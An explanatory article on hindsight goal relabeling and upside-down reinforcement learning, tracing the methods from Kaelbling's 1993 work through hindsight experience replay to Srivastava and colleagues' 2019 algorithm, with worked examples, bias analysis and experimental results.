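# Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning and Hindsight Goal Relabeling

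## Rewards, goals and what relabeling does

Hindsight relabeling is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. When an attempt at one goal ends somewhere else, the technique stores the attempt as a success at reaching the place where it ended. Leslie Kaelbling described the idea in 1993, and it spread widely after 2017, when researchers at OpenAI used it to train robot arms in simulation. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, and *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a working algorithm. This method relies much more heavily on relabeling. It drops most of the usual machinery of reinforcement learning and trains a program only to imitate its own relabeled attempts. The program takes an instruction such as "obtain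 this much reward in this many steps" as input and learns to reproduce the actions that accompanied that result in past attempts.

### States, actions and returns

For example, a robot arm might push a block along a strip of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. The block starts on square 3. At each step the arm pushes it one square left or right, and the attempt ends after two pushes. The designers want the block on square 5, so they set a reward of 1 if it ends there and 0 otherwise.

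The program that controls the arm is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. A push is an action. The state describes the situation and must include everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. Here the state is the block's position and the number of pushes left, because a block on square 3 can still reach square 5 with two pushes left but not with one. The step from one state to the next is a transition. A problem with states of this kind, actions, transition probabilities and rewards is a Markov decision process, and nearly all reinforcement learning theory is about these processes.

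A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An episode is one run from start to finish. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) defines the return as the sum of the rewards over an episode or part of one. Practitioners often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which helps training when episodes are long, but an episode of two pushes needs no discounting.

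The Q-value of an action is the expected return after taking that action in a given state and then following a given policy. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, as it is here, the Q-value is the probability of success. If the policy is a coin flip at every step, pushing right from square 3 has a Q-value of ½, because the block moves to square 4 and the coin then gives another push to the right half the time. Pushing left from square 3 has a Q-value of 0, because one further push cannot bring the block to square 5. The Q-value depends on the policy, so if the policy always pushes right, the Q-value of the first push to the right rises to 1.

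On this strip, the same push from the same square always has the same effect, so the environment is deterministic. If the strip were greased so that a push sometimes moved the block two squares instead of one, the environment would be stochastic, meaning that the same action in the same state could lead to different results. The difference will be important because a record of a lucky slide looks exactly like a record of a well-chosen push.

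### Labels and grades

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with a label, which is the right answer, and training pushes the model's output toward that label. In reinforcement learning, the agent gets only a score for what it did. Barto and Dietterich's 2004 chapter, *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrates the difference with a person looking for mobile-phone reception. The signal bars show how good the current spot is, but not where the best spot is or even which way to walk, so the person has to try places and remember the good ones. On the strip, a supervised learner would get an example whose input is "block on square 3, two pushes remaining" and whose label is "push right". A reinforcement learner that pushes left twice from there gets only a score of 0.

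Labels are easy to turn into scores. Jaeger and Geiger trained an image classifier on the standard CIFAR-10 dataset by giving a reward of 1 for the correct class and 0 for each of the others, and fitting Q-values to those rewards. The classifier reached 95.4% accuracy, against 95.1% for the same network with the ordinary supervised loss. They could do this because they knew the reward for all ten possible answers to every picture, whereas an agent in the world learns the reward only for the action it took.

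Barto and Dietterich wrote of the opposite conversion, from reinforcement learning to supervised learning, "In general, there is no way to do this." The goal of supervised learning is to predict outputs correctly wherever inputs are likely to fall, while the goal of reinforcement learning is to find the choice with the highest reward, which the feedback doesn't identify. In tasks with many steps, the agent's own actions also determine which states it meets. Barto and Dietterich give the example of a model that learns to steer a car by copying a good driver, a method known as behavioral cloning. The driver never puts a wheel off the road, so the examples don't show what to do there. A model that is right 99.99% of the time on the driver's states can still drift to the edge once, reach a state it wasn't trained for, and crash.

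The standard answer to the missing labels is to learn Q-values and then take the action with the highest one. Here a second difficulty comes in. For a push right from square 3, the immediate reward is 0, and what the push is worth depends on what square 4 is worth. So methods such as Q-learning train the estimate toward

target = reward + highest estimated Q-value in the next state.

If the current estimate for pushing right from square 4 is 0.2, then the target for pushing right from square 3 is also 0.2, even though the true value of that push is 1 for an agent that acts well afterwards. Training a value estimate toward a target that contains another value estimate is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from single transitions without waiting for the end of an episode, and it is often efficient. But the targets move as the estimates move, and with neural networks the process can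 become unstable. A common remedy is to compute the targets with a second copy of the network that changes more slowly. Much of the appeal of upside-down reinforcement learning is that it avoids this problem, because its targets are recorded actions, which stay the same throughout training.

Rare rewards make this worse. A robot that chooses each push by coin flip gets the block to square 5 in one episode out of four. On a longer strip, with the target ten pushes away and ten pushes allowed, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes. Until the first success, every return is 0, so the returns give no reason to prefer one action over another.

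### One failed attempt, relabeled

Now suppose the designers name a different target square in each episode and give it to the policy as an input, called the command. In one episode they command square 5 (A), but the untrained robot pushes the block left twice and leaves it on square 1 (B). B is the achieved outcome, meaning what the attempt actually brought about. Relabeling replaces the command stored with the attempt, "A", with the achieved outcome, "B", so the log now contains a successful execution of the command "B".

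The altered record is still accurate because, as Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the environment responds to them. The block moves left when pushed left, whatever the command was. They give the example of a hockey player who shoots to the right of the net and so learns how to score in a net placed further to the right.

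*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that the procedure needs a way to determine which goal a state achieves and a way to tell success from failure for any substituted goal. Both are trivial for a block on a table, but neither is trivial for a command such as "tidy the kitchen without waking anyone".

Intermediate positions are achieved outcomes too, so one failed attempt gives several examples. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, use every pair of an earlier and a later state, and include the number of steps between them in the command. The two pushes to the left then yield three examples:

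| Block on | Command | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| square 3 | square 2, in one push | push left |
| square 3 | square 1, in two pushes | push left |
| square 2 | square 1, in one push | push left |

An attempt with 50 recorded states would yield 1,225.

This is how relabeling partly gets around Barto and Dietterich's objection. The log still contains no label for the best action, but it does contain a label for the action that came before a given outcome. For an agent whose whole job is to bring about commanded outcomes, that label may be a close enough substitute. Most of the later dispute is about how close it is.

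### Two uses for the same record

Researchers have used relabeled attempts in two different ways. Some recompute the reward under the new command and pass the record to a reinforcement learning algorithm, while others discard the reward and imitate the recorded action. The literature often conflates the two because the relabeling step is identical, but *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them.

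In the first use, hindsight experience replay, the record "from square 2, push left, land on square 1" enters the log twice, under command A with reward 0 and under command B with reward 1. A value learner trains on both, so it now has a success to learn from, and bootstrapping carries the value of that success back to square 3. A policy commanded to reach B might have acted differently from the one commanded to reach A, so the relabeled data do not come from the policy whose values the algorithm is trying to learn. The algorithm therefore has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy from data generated by another, the behavior policy. Q-learning qualifies because its target uses the highest-valued next action, whatever the robot did next. This use adds data but doesn't change the reinforcement learning method, which still has moving targets.

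The second use does away with value estimates. The learner fits an outcome-conditioned policy, which takes a state and a command and predicts the action recorded in attempts that achieved that command. In symbols, training maximizes the average of

log π(action | state, command)

over the relabeled examples, where π is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it is behavioral cloning with the agent's own past in the place of the expert. The command can be a place, as on the strip, or a return, and then the result is a return-conditioned policy.

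The strip shows why this might work. If a coin flip chooses each push, the log will eventually contain all four possible episodes in about equal numbers. Left-left ends on square 1, right-right ends on square 5, and left-right and right-left both end on square 3. After relabeling, every episode that matches the command "square 5, in two pushes" began with a push to the right, so the trained policy pushes right, and from square 4 it pushes right again. It reaches the commanded square even though the behavior policy was random. This depends on the log containing the outcome. If the coin had never come up right-right, the policy would have to rely on the network's extrapolation for square 5. Coverage is how often the data contain the outcome that somebody will later command.

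The example also leaves out a problem with slow routes. Suppose an episode has four pushes, and the robot goes right, left, left, left, from square 3 to square 1 by way of square 4. This is a perfect example of reaching square 1 in four pushes but a bad example of reaching it as soon as possible. If the command left out the number of pushes, a learner would treat the attempt as a reason to push right when the target is on the left. Ghosh and colleagues state that a relabeled attempt is optimal only if optimal means being at the goal when time runs out, so relabeling does not turn a poor attempt into a good one when the aim is to get there fastest.

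Imitation also discards evidence that the value learner keeps. The failed episode is evidence that left-left does not lead to A, and relabeling the episode removes that evidence. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the method's central weakness, since an agent with bad early habits will relabel the results of those habits as successes and reinforce them. To address this, they also score each attempt against the original command, using a learned measure of how close the outcome came to the commanded goal.

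Experiments disagree on whether relabeled data is better used for imitation or for value-based learning. Ghosh and colleagues report that imitating relabeled attempts beat value-based methods on several simulated robot tasks. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, found instead that Q-learning on relabeled data did better than behavioral cloning, and that simply adding the two objectives together did worse. Imitation helped only when they restricted it to actions that, according to the Q-values, brought the agent closer to its goal. Value-based methods are notoriously sensitive to their settings, so either comparison alone is probably weak evidence. Still, Zhang and Stadie's result suggests that value estimates contribute something that relabeling alone does not.

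### What the history has to settle

Imitating relabeled attempts finds good policies on the strip. Ghosh and colleagues prove a version of this result for deterministic environments, provided that the behavior policy has some chance of taking every action and that training fits the data closely in every state. The result may not hold if moves on the strip can slip at random or if the logs contain little data.

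Most of these methods also repeat the procedure over several rounds. In each round, the agent imitates its relabeled attempts, then uses the updated policy to make new ones. Each round may not bring the agent closer to the best policy, which raises the questions of whether repetition helps and whether the policy converges.

Srivastava and colleagues say that upside-down reinforcement learning does not formally maximize expected returns, and some have hoped that an agent trained to obey commands would therefore be safer than one trained to get as much reward as it can. But their algorithm keeps the highest-return episodes for training and then commands returns at or above the average of the best of them. No single step maximizes returns, but it is harder to say whether the loop as a whole does.

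## 1993 to 2018: relabeling failed attempts to train a value function

A reward given only on success is the easiest to specify but one of the hardest to learn from, because the agent may never succeed and so never receive it. Designers often add hints, such as a bonus for moving closer to the target, but these take work to get right. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a brick-stacking robot whose designers had to weight five reward terms carefully.

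"Hindsight Experience Replay" isolates this risk in a small puzzle. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has n flips to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It gets −1 for every step that doesn't produce the target. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion possible rows, and an episode passes through at most 41 of them, so an untrained agent's chance of hitting the target is no better than about 1 in 27 billion. In practice, every reward it records is −1. Extra reward for visiting unfamiliar rows doesn't help, because no agent could visit a useful share of a trillion rows.

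The solution that worked in 2017 drew on the older ideas that an agent can learn about goals other than the one it is pursuing and that a single network can represent the values for all of them.

### Learning about every goal from every step

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, studied agents whose goal changes over time, as a delivery robot's does. Kaelbling's algorithm, DG-learning, keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. The entry estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach the goal if it starts with that action and then acts as well as possible. After a step from state s to state s′, the algorithm moves the entry for goal g toward

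1 + the smallest entry for g among the actions available in s′.

This is bootstrapping, with a count of steps in place of a reward. In a companion paper from the same year, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling pointed out that the goal matters to this calculation only for bookkeeping, so the agent can repeat it for every goal after every step, whatever it was trying to do. On the strip of five squares, without the limit of two pushes, suppose one push moves the block from square 3 to square 4. If the entries for square 4 are already right, the agent learns that starting with a push to the right takes one push to reach square 4, two to reach square 5, three to reach square 2 and four to reach square 1. The table therefore also records bad ways of reaching a goal, such as starting with a push to the right to reach square 1.

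Kaelbling found that when goals changed, this method needed about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning did. The extra updates don't help with the goal the agent is pursuing at the time, so the saving comes entirely from transfer to other goals. However, the table grows with the square of the number of states, and the work per update grows with the number of goals. To reduce both, Kaelbling divided the map into regions around landmarks and had the agent aim for the next landmark on its way. This version ran more than three times as fast and learned sooner, but ended up performing somewhat worse.

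A table also gives no useful value for a goal it has never updated. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a neural network that takes both a state and a goal as input. In their preferred design, one part of the network turns the state into a list of numbers, another part does the same for the goal, and a simple comparison of the two lists gives the value. Because similar goals get similar lists, the network can estimate values for goals outside its training set. They trained one on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested it on goals in the fourth, where it scored 24% on a scale from 0 for random behavior to 100% for the best possible. That is modest, but with a separate value function for each goal, those for the fourth room would have had no training at all. They also warned that training is prone to instability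 when the network bootstraps from its own estimates while generalizing across goals.

None of this creates new rewards. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, found that a universal value function failed to learn once their test environment had six dimensions, because random motion almost never came close enough to the commanded point to earn a reward.

### Hindsight experience replay step by step

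Andrychowicz and colleagues supplied the missing successes by taking the extra goals from what the agent had just achieved. Training repeats this cycle:

1. Draw a goal and a starting state, and run the policy for one episode with that goal as its command, with some randomness added for exploration.
2. Store every transition with the commanded goal and the reward under it.
3. For every transition, pick some extra goals, recompute the reward under each and store a further copy with the new goal and the new reward.
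4. Draw random batches from the store and train on them as with any other stored experience.

An episode of the bit puzzle with four bits might go as follows. The command is 1011, and the agent ends on 1001.

| Row before | Bit flipped | Row after | Reward for goal 1011 | Reward for goal 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | second | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 0100 | fourth | 0101 | −1 | −1 |
| 0101 | first | 1101 | −1 | −1 |
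| 1101 | second | 1001 | −1 | 0 |

The simplest way of picking goals, called "final", adds one copy of every transition, with the last row, 1001, as its goal. Another way, called "future", adds k copies of every transition, with goals drawn at random from the rows that came after it in the same episode. The flip from 0100 to 0101 could then get the goal 0101, 1101 or 1001, and if the goal is 0101, the flip reaches it immediately.

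The agent wasted two flips here by flipping the second bit and later flipping it back. A learner that imitated the relabeled episode would copy the waste, which is the problem of slow routes from the previous section. A value learner penalizes the extra flips. Ignoring the discount, the return on the way to 1001 is −3 if the agent starts with the second bit and −1 if it starts with the first or the fourth, so the learner will choose the short route once it has records of both.

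In the experiments, ordinary deep Q-learning solved the puzzle up to 13 bits, and with relabeling it easily solved 50 bits. Thirteen bits have only 8,192 possible arrangements, few enough for an agent to hit some targets by luck. Fifty bits have about a quadrillion, so the trained agent must have handled targets it had never seen. The network had presumably learned something close to the general rule of flipping the bits that differ from the target.

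The relabeled copies need an off-policy learner, since the policy might have flipped different bits if the command had been 1001. Methods that add up several recorded rewards before they bootstrap have the same problem, because those rewards depend on actions chosen under the old command. *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents two algorithms that reduce the resulting error. Relabeling can also work without Q-learning. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) combines it with a method that adjusts the policy directly. This method learned the 8-bit puzzle as efficiently as deep Q-learning with relabeling and the 16-bit puzzle slightly more efficiently. Deep Q-learning without relabeling learned neither.

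### Robot arms and hands

No standard tasks with many goals existed, so Andrychowicz and colleagues built three in a physics simulator, each using an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm moves a box to a spot on a table with its fingers locked. In the sliding task, it hits a puck so that the puck stops at a target out of the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, it grasps a box and carries it to a point in the air. An episode counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. They used the learning algorithm DDPG, which trains one network to choose continuous movements and another to estimate their Q-values.

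Over five training runs per setting, DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states brought some progress on sliding and none on the others. With relabeling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. Relabeling also helped when the target was the same in every episode, but the agent learned faster when targets varied. Training on many goals can therefore help even if only one matters.

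Extra goals drawn from anywhere in the same episode were good enough for pushing and pick-and-place, but only the "future" strategy, with four or eight extra goals per transition, came close to solving sliding, the hardest task. Drawing goals from all of training worked worst. Results declined with more than eight extra goals because too few records with the real command remained in the store.

Rewards based on the distance to the target failed on all three tasks, with or without relabeling. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that such a reward penalizes clumsy early contact, and they saw some agents learn not to touch the box. However, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, tested revised versions of the tasks and found that DDPG with relabeling could learn from distance rewards, though it did better with rewards that only marked success or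 failure. They also added tasks in which a simulated hand with 24 joints had to turn a block, an egg or a pen in its palm. DDPG alone often learned nothing on these tasks, while DDPG with relabeling learned partly successful policies on all of them, though the pen task remained unsolved.

In the 2017 pick-and-place experiments, the researchers started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, because they couldn't train the task otherwise. Relabeling can only use outcomes that occur, so a robot that never lifts the box gets no examples of reaching a goal in the air. They later found that starting with the box in the gripper was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table, which presumably let the agent work up from easy goals. They also ran the policy on a physical robot without training it further on that robot. It succeeded in two of five trials, and in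 five of five after they retrained it in simulation with small errors added to its observations. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the policy could work outside the simulator.

### How luck inflates a Q-value

Each relabeled record is accurate on its own, but the collection can still mislead because the algorithm picks the extra goal after seeing how the attempt turned out.

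Suppose a robot can shove a block across a greasy patch. One time in four the block stops on the target, A, and otherwise it slides into a gutter, B, and stays there. The robot tries this 100 times with the command A and succeeds 25 times. The algorithm stores each attempt once with A as the goal and four more times with the achieved outcome as the goal.

| Stored goal | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
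| A, as commanded | 25 | 75 |
| A, after relabeling | 100 | 0 |
| B, after relabeling | 300 | 0 |

With a reward of 1 for success, the Q-value of the shove under the command A should be 0.25. The store contains 200 records with the goal A, and 125 of them are successes, so the learner estimates 0.625. For the gutter, whose true value is 0.75, the estimate is 1, since every record with that goal is a success. In general, a single action that succeeds with probability p and gets k relabeled copies ends up with the estimate

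(k + 1)p / (1 + kp),

which is correct only when p is 0 or 1.

The inflation can change what the robot does. Suppose the robot also has a slow route that always puts the block on A in seven pushes. With a discount factor of 0.9, that route is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Relabeling doesn't change this value, because the route's outcome doesn't depend on chance. Shoving the block across the grease is worth only 0.25, so the robot should take the slow route. But relabeling inflates the shove's value to 0.625, so the robot chooses the shove.

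Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this survivorship bias. In their example, a robot on a grid can take a short path through a square that permanently stops it 75% of the time, or a longer path around that square. Q-learning with relabeling chose the short path and reached the goal less often than Q-learning without relabeling.

Blier and Ollivier proved that the problem can be created in any finite environment with many goals. They add an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Relabeling treats the action as a success at reaching whichever state it produced, and they show that its learned Q-value is too high for every goal and from every state where the agent can still move. In their tests, the agent learned to choose the freezing action every time. They also proved that relabeling introduces no bias into Q-learning if the environment is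 deterministic and every goal is reachable from every starting state.

### Corrections, and whether they are needed

Researchers have used the word "bias" for at least three different problems with relabeling, and fixing one does little for the others. In *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) argue that a relabeled record overstates how likely its events are, because the policy, given the new goal, would probably not have chosen the recorded action. To compensate, they make the rewards on relabeled records larger than the rewards on real ones. This sped up learning on two simulated arm tasks, though ordinary relabeling eventually caught up in some tests. Their diagnosis is doubtful, because an off-policy learner doesn't need the policy to agree with the recorded action. The larger rewards also worsen the bias caused by luck. If relabeled successes earned double, one of the weightings they tried,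 the greasy shove would have an estimated value of 1.125, more than a guaranteed success is worth.

Manela and Biess (2019), in *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization*, dealt with goals that the agent had met before it acted. If the arm never touches the box, the box ends where it started, and relabeling credits the arm's movements with putting it there. They remove a relabeled record if its goal was already met before the action. This is sensible and takes little computation, but the lucky shoves would all pass the filter, since the block was not on A before the shove.

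Plappert and colleagues had pointed out the problem of luck in 2018 and called for an unbiased version. They suggested importance sampling, which weights each record to correct for how the records were chosen, but expected it to make learning too noisy. Schramm and colleagues worked out such weights for a mixture of relabeled goals and goals drawn independently of what happened. A transition gets a low weight if it made its stored goal much more likely and a high weight if it made the goal less likely. Of the 200 records for goal A, half carry a goal chosen before the attempt and half a goal chosen afterwards. The formula then gives each success a weight of 0.4 and each failure a weight of 2, so the successes count for 50 and the failures for 150, which restores the correct value of 0.25.

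In a real task the probabilities behind the weights are unknown, so a second output of the network has to learn them. Large weights also make training noisy, so Schramm and colleagues limit them to a range around 1. They got the best performance with a fairly tight range, from about 0.77 to 1.3. In the example, that range would bring the estimate down only to about 0.50, so limiting the noise that Plappert and colleagues worried about would leave the estimate too high.

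For each state the agent visits, Blier and Ollivier's method directly raises the estimate for the goal that this state satisfies, by an amount they calculate exactly. It then does an ordinary bootstrapped update for a goal drawn at random rather than chosen by outcome, so lucky and unlucky transitions count in their true proportions. The method has no bias in stochastic environments, but it is noisier than hindsight experience replay and less efficient in deterministic environments. When Schramm and colleagues tried this kind of update, the estimates at achieved goals grew unchecked until an update for a randomly drawn goal nearby sent them back to zero.

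Plappert and colleagues wrote of the bias, "we have not noticed this in practice", but this is limited evidence that it is harmless outside constructed examples. Their benchmark ran on simulated physics in which the same motion has the same result, and Blier and Ollivier proved that no bias should appear in that case. When there is randomness but it is mild, the error is small. By the formula above, an action that works 95 times in 100 gets an estimate of 0.99 instead of 0.95, which will rarely change a decision. Schramm and colleagues also prove that when goals vary continuously, as positions do, the correct values still satisfy the learning target for the commanded goal, because an achieved position almost never matches the commanded one exactly. Bias then gets in only as the network generalizes between nearby goals, but that can still ruin a policy, as the freezing action did in a continuous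 environment. The corrections seem worth using where a single gamble can end the attempt, but probably not for a robot arm with slightly noisy joints.

### Updating every goal, and goals with internal structure

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes hindsight experience replay as still the usual way to relabel when the reward is a yes or no at the end. The paper revives Kaelbling's updates for all goals. Its network takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every action under every goal, so one pass updates them all. Relabeling each transition with each of 512 goals would make every training batch 512 times larger. The method ran only 34% slower than training on a single goal per transition, and 264 times faster than relabeling one goal at a time. Because it updates every goal after every transition, it doesn't pick goals by outcome, so it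 should avoid the inflation in the greasy-patch example.

The method was tested on Craftax, a survival game with a new world in every episode and goals that range from collecting a piece of wood to crafting a diamond pickaxe. It beat networks that take the goal as an input when there were 512 goals, but not in a simpler version of the game with 136. It did well on hard goals and sometimes worse on easy ones. The paper's explanation is that a network that isn't given the goal has to spread its capacity over all of them. Training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside the all-goals network, which acted as its teacher, gave strong results on both sets of goals. The approach needs a finite list of goals, and with continuous actions the policy update again requires a lot of computation, because each goal needs its own pass through the value network.

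*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) changes what counts as an achieved goal. It writes goals as sets of logical statements, called atoms, such as "block a is on block b" and "block b is on block c". Ordinary relabeling would take the complete final state as the new goal, including details irrelevant to the original goal. The paper compares this with keeping only the atoms of the original goal that the attempt made true, so an attempt that builds half the tower is relabeled with that half as its goal. This gives no new goal when the original is a single atom. A further version replaces the block names with variables, so a tower of the right shape counts even if it uses the wrong blocks. With both alternatives, the agent learned general policies on large planning problems, some with billions of states, and the relabeled goals grew harder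 as it improved. The problems are all deterministic, so the bias from luck doesn't arise.

Both of these extensions, like the original method, assume that a state is enough to tell whether a goal has been met. Many rewards also depend on earlier events. If the task is to carry a cup across a room without spilling, the last transition looks the same whether or not the cup spilled on the way, so nobody can recompute its reward from the stored record. The designer can add a marker to the state for whether the cup has spilled. But for a reward that depends on a long sequence of events, the state would have to include most of the history. Hardly any state would then occur twice, and each achieved goal would be nearly as specific as the episode it came from. The Craftax goals avoid this problem because the designers chose only conditions that a single observation can verify. A command for a total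 score over an episode raises the same difficulty, since the score so far has to be part of the record. Upside-down reinforcement learning took up such commands in 2019 without a value function.

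## 2019: upside-down reinforcement learning

In 2004 Barto and Dietterich saw no general way to turn reinforcement learning into supervised learning, and that was still the usual view in 2019. Part of their argument was that a learner can't tell from an action alone that it is the best one, so it has to try worse alternatives too. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory, by contrast, can stop on finding the entry.

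In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed a controller that takes a state and a desired return and produces an action, whereas a Q-value function takes a state and an action and predicts the return. The learner can label a past attempt with its result, such as 100 points in 50 steps, without knowing which attempt was best, because the label depends only on that attempt. Srivastava and colleagues, who worked with Schmidhuber at the Swiss company NNAISENSE, developed an algorithm that tested the proposal.

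### The deadly triad

Hindsight experience replay still needed a value function, which it learned by combining bootstrapping and off-policy data with a neural network that generalizes from one state to others. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the deadly triad in their textbook, because it can make value estimates grow without limit.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) starts from a small 1997 example that shows the mechanism. There are two states, and the first leads to the second. Every reward is 0, so the correct value of both is 0. The estimates share one adjustable weight, w, with the first state valued at w and the second at 2w. If w is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so training raises w. This also raises the second state's estimate, and therefore the target.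 At w = 1.1 the target is 1.98, and the gap between the first state's estimate and its target has grown from 0.8 to 0.88. An agent learning from its own current behavior would update the second state several times for each update to the first, and those updates would pull w back toward 0. With off-policy data, updates to the second state may be too rare to stop w from growing.

To find out how often this happens, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games. They limited the rewards so that no true value could exceed 100. Plain Q-learning produced estimates above 100 in 61% of runs. Some estimates passed a million, but all eventually came back down. Bootstrapping from a second, slowly changing copy of the network was the most effective remedy. Larger networks were less stable, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Overall, the triad made training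 less stable but rarely caused it to fail completely.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says the problem arises because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimize a fixed objective. Learning only from the current policy's own data can reduce the risk, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that such training can also diverge. Upside-down reinforcement learning avoids the problem by not bootstrapping.

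Schmidhuber also wanted to get rid of discount factors. A factor of 0.99 shrinks a reward 500 steps away to less than 1% of its original value. An agent that receives the time limit as part of its command can use undiscounted rewards.

### The behavior function

The core of the method is the behavior function, an outcome-conditioned policy whose command has two parts, a desired return d and a desired horizon h, meaning the number of steps in which to obtain it. For a state s, it gives the probability of each action a among the attempts that went on to earn exactly d in the next h steps. With a small number of states and actions, anyone can compute it from the records by counting:

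B(a, s, d, h) = N(a, s, d, h) / N(s, d, h)

The denominator is the number of recorded segments that start in s, last h steps and earn d in total. The numerator is the number of those segments whose first action is a.

Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with a deterministic environment of four states. From state s₀, action a₁ earns a reward of 2 and leads to s₁, while a₂ earns 1 and ends the episode in s₂. From s₁, the only action, a₃, earns −1 and ends the episode in s₃. Episodes start in s₀ or s₁, so only three are possible: a₂ alone, a₁ followed by a₃, and a₃ alone. Counting the segments of these episodes gives the whole behavior function.

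| State | Desired return | Desired horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

The second and third rows show why the command needs a horizon. In both, the desired return from s₀ is 1, but the agent can get it in one step with a₂ or in two steps with a₁ and then a₃ (2 − 1 = 1). Each command here has one matching action, but in other environments a command can have several. If a₂ earned 2 instead of 1, both a₁ and a₂ would yield a return of 2 in one step, and the behavior function would give each a probability of ½.

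The formula gives the share of successful attempts that began with a given action, which is different from the chance that the action succeeds. The paper's description in words does not clearly distinguish the two. The difference doesn't matter in this example, but it becomes important when luck affects the outcome.

Counting also fails for commands and states that are not in the records. The table has no row for a return of 3, and in an environment with continuous positions and speeds, hardly any state occurs twice. Srivastava and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict the recorded action from the state and the command, hoping it will generalize. In their example, an agent that has hit a ball a few times and seen how fast it went should hit harder to make the ball go faster than ever before.

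### The training loop

Schmidhuber wanted the agent to learn from every segment of its past. An attempt of 1,000 steps has about half a million segments, and each is an example of obtaining some return in some number of steps. Srivastava and colleagues simplified this into a loop aimed at high returns. The numbers below are their settings for LunarLander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft.

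1. Run 50 episodes with random actions and store them.
2. Keep only the episodes with the highest returns, up to 600.
3. Pick an episode and a time step at random. The input is the state at that step, with the return from there to the end of the episode and the number of steps left. The label is the action the agent took. Train on many such examples.
4. Take the 100 best stored episodes. Set the desired horizon to their average length, and draw the desired return at random between their average return and one standard deviation above it.
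5. Run 20 new episodes with commands of this kind, add them to the store and return to step 2.

In step 3, every segment runs to the end of its episode, so 1,000 steps yield 1,000 examples instead of half a million. In the four-state environment, this would remove the first row of the table, because the segment that earns 2 in one step stops before the episode ends. Srivastava and colleagues accept having fewer examples because the agent only ever gets commands about the whole remaining episode, and a smaller set of commands is easier to learn.

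As an example of step 4, suppose the four best episodes earned 100, 100, 140 and 140 and lasted 300 steps on average. Their average return is 120 and the standard deviation is 20, so the next command might be "earn 135 in 300 steps". The program updates the command after each step, so if the first step earns −2, the command becomes "earn 137 in 299 steps". In LunarLander, a run of penalties could raise the target return above what is achievable, so during tests the researchers capped it at an estimate of the highest possible return.

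Steps 2 and 4 push returns upward. The agent samples its actions from the predicted probabilities, so some new episodes turn out better than the old ones, and these set the level of the next commands. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a division of labor between a manager, which issues commands, and a worker, which carries them out. The worker's problem is supervised learning. The manager still has to find out how high a return is possible, so the part of reinforcement learning that Barto and Dietterich considered irreducible has moved into the choice of commands. Here a simple rule makes that choice, but Srivastava and colleagues warn that a poor choice can stall learning, and they expect harder tasks to need better exploration.

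### Four tasks, with immediate and delayed rewards

The 2019 experiments compared the algorithm with well-known methods from 2015 to 2017, including deep Q-learning (DQN) and A2C, which improves a policy using a value estimate. On tasks with continuous movements, they compared it with DDPG, the learner used in the first hindsight experience replay experiments, and with TRPO and PPO, which limit how far the policy can change in one update. Srivastava and colleagues searched for good settings for each method and then did 20 new training runs per task, because they had found that comparisons with fewer runs were often misleading.

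| Task | What the agent does | Result of upside-down reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | lands a spacecraft | solved it; about level with DQN, behind A2C |
| TakeCover | dodges fireballs, seeing only the screen | well ahead of DQN and A2C |
| Swimmer | moves a three-part robot through thick fluid | ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | balances a two-part pole on a cart | much slower; a few runs failed |

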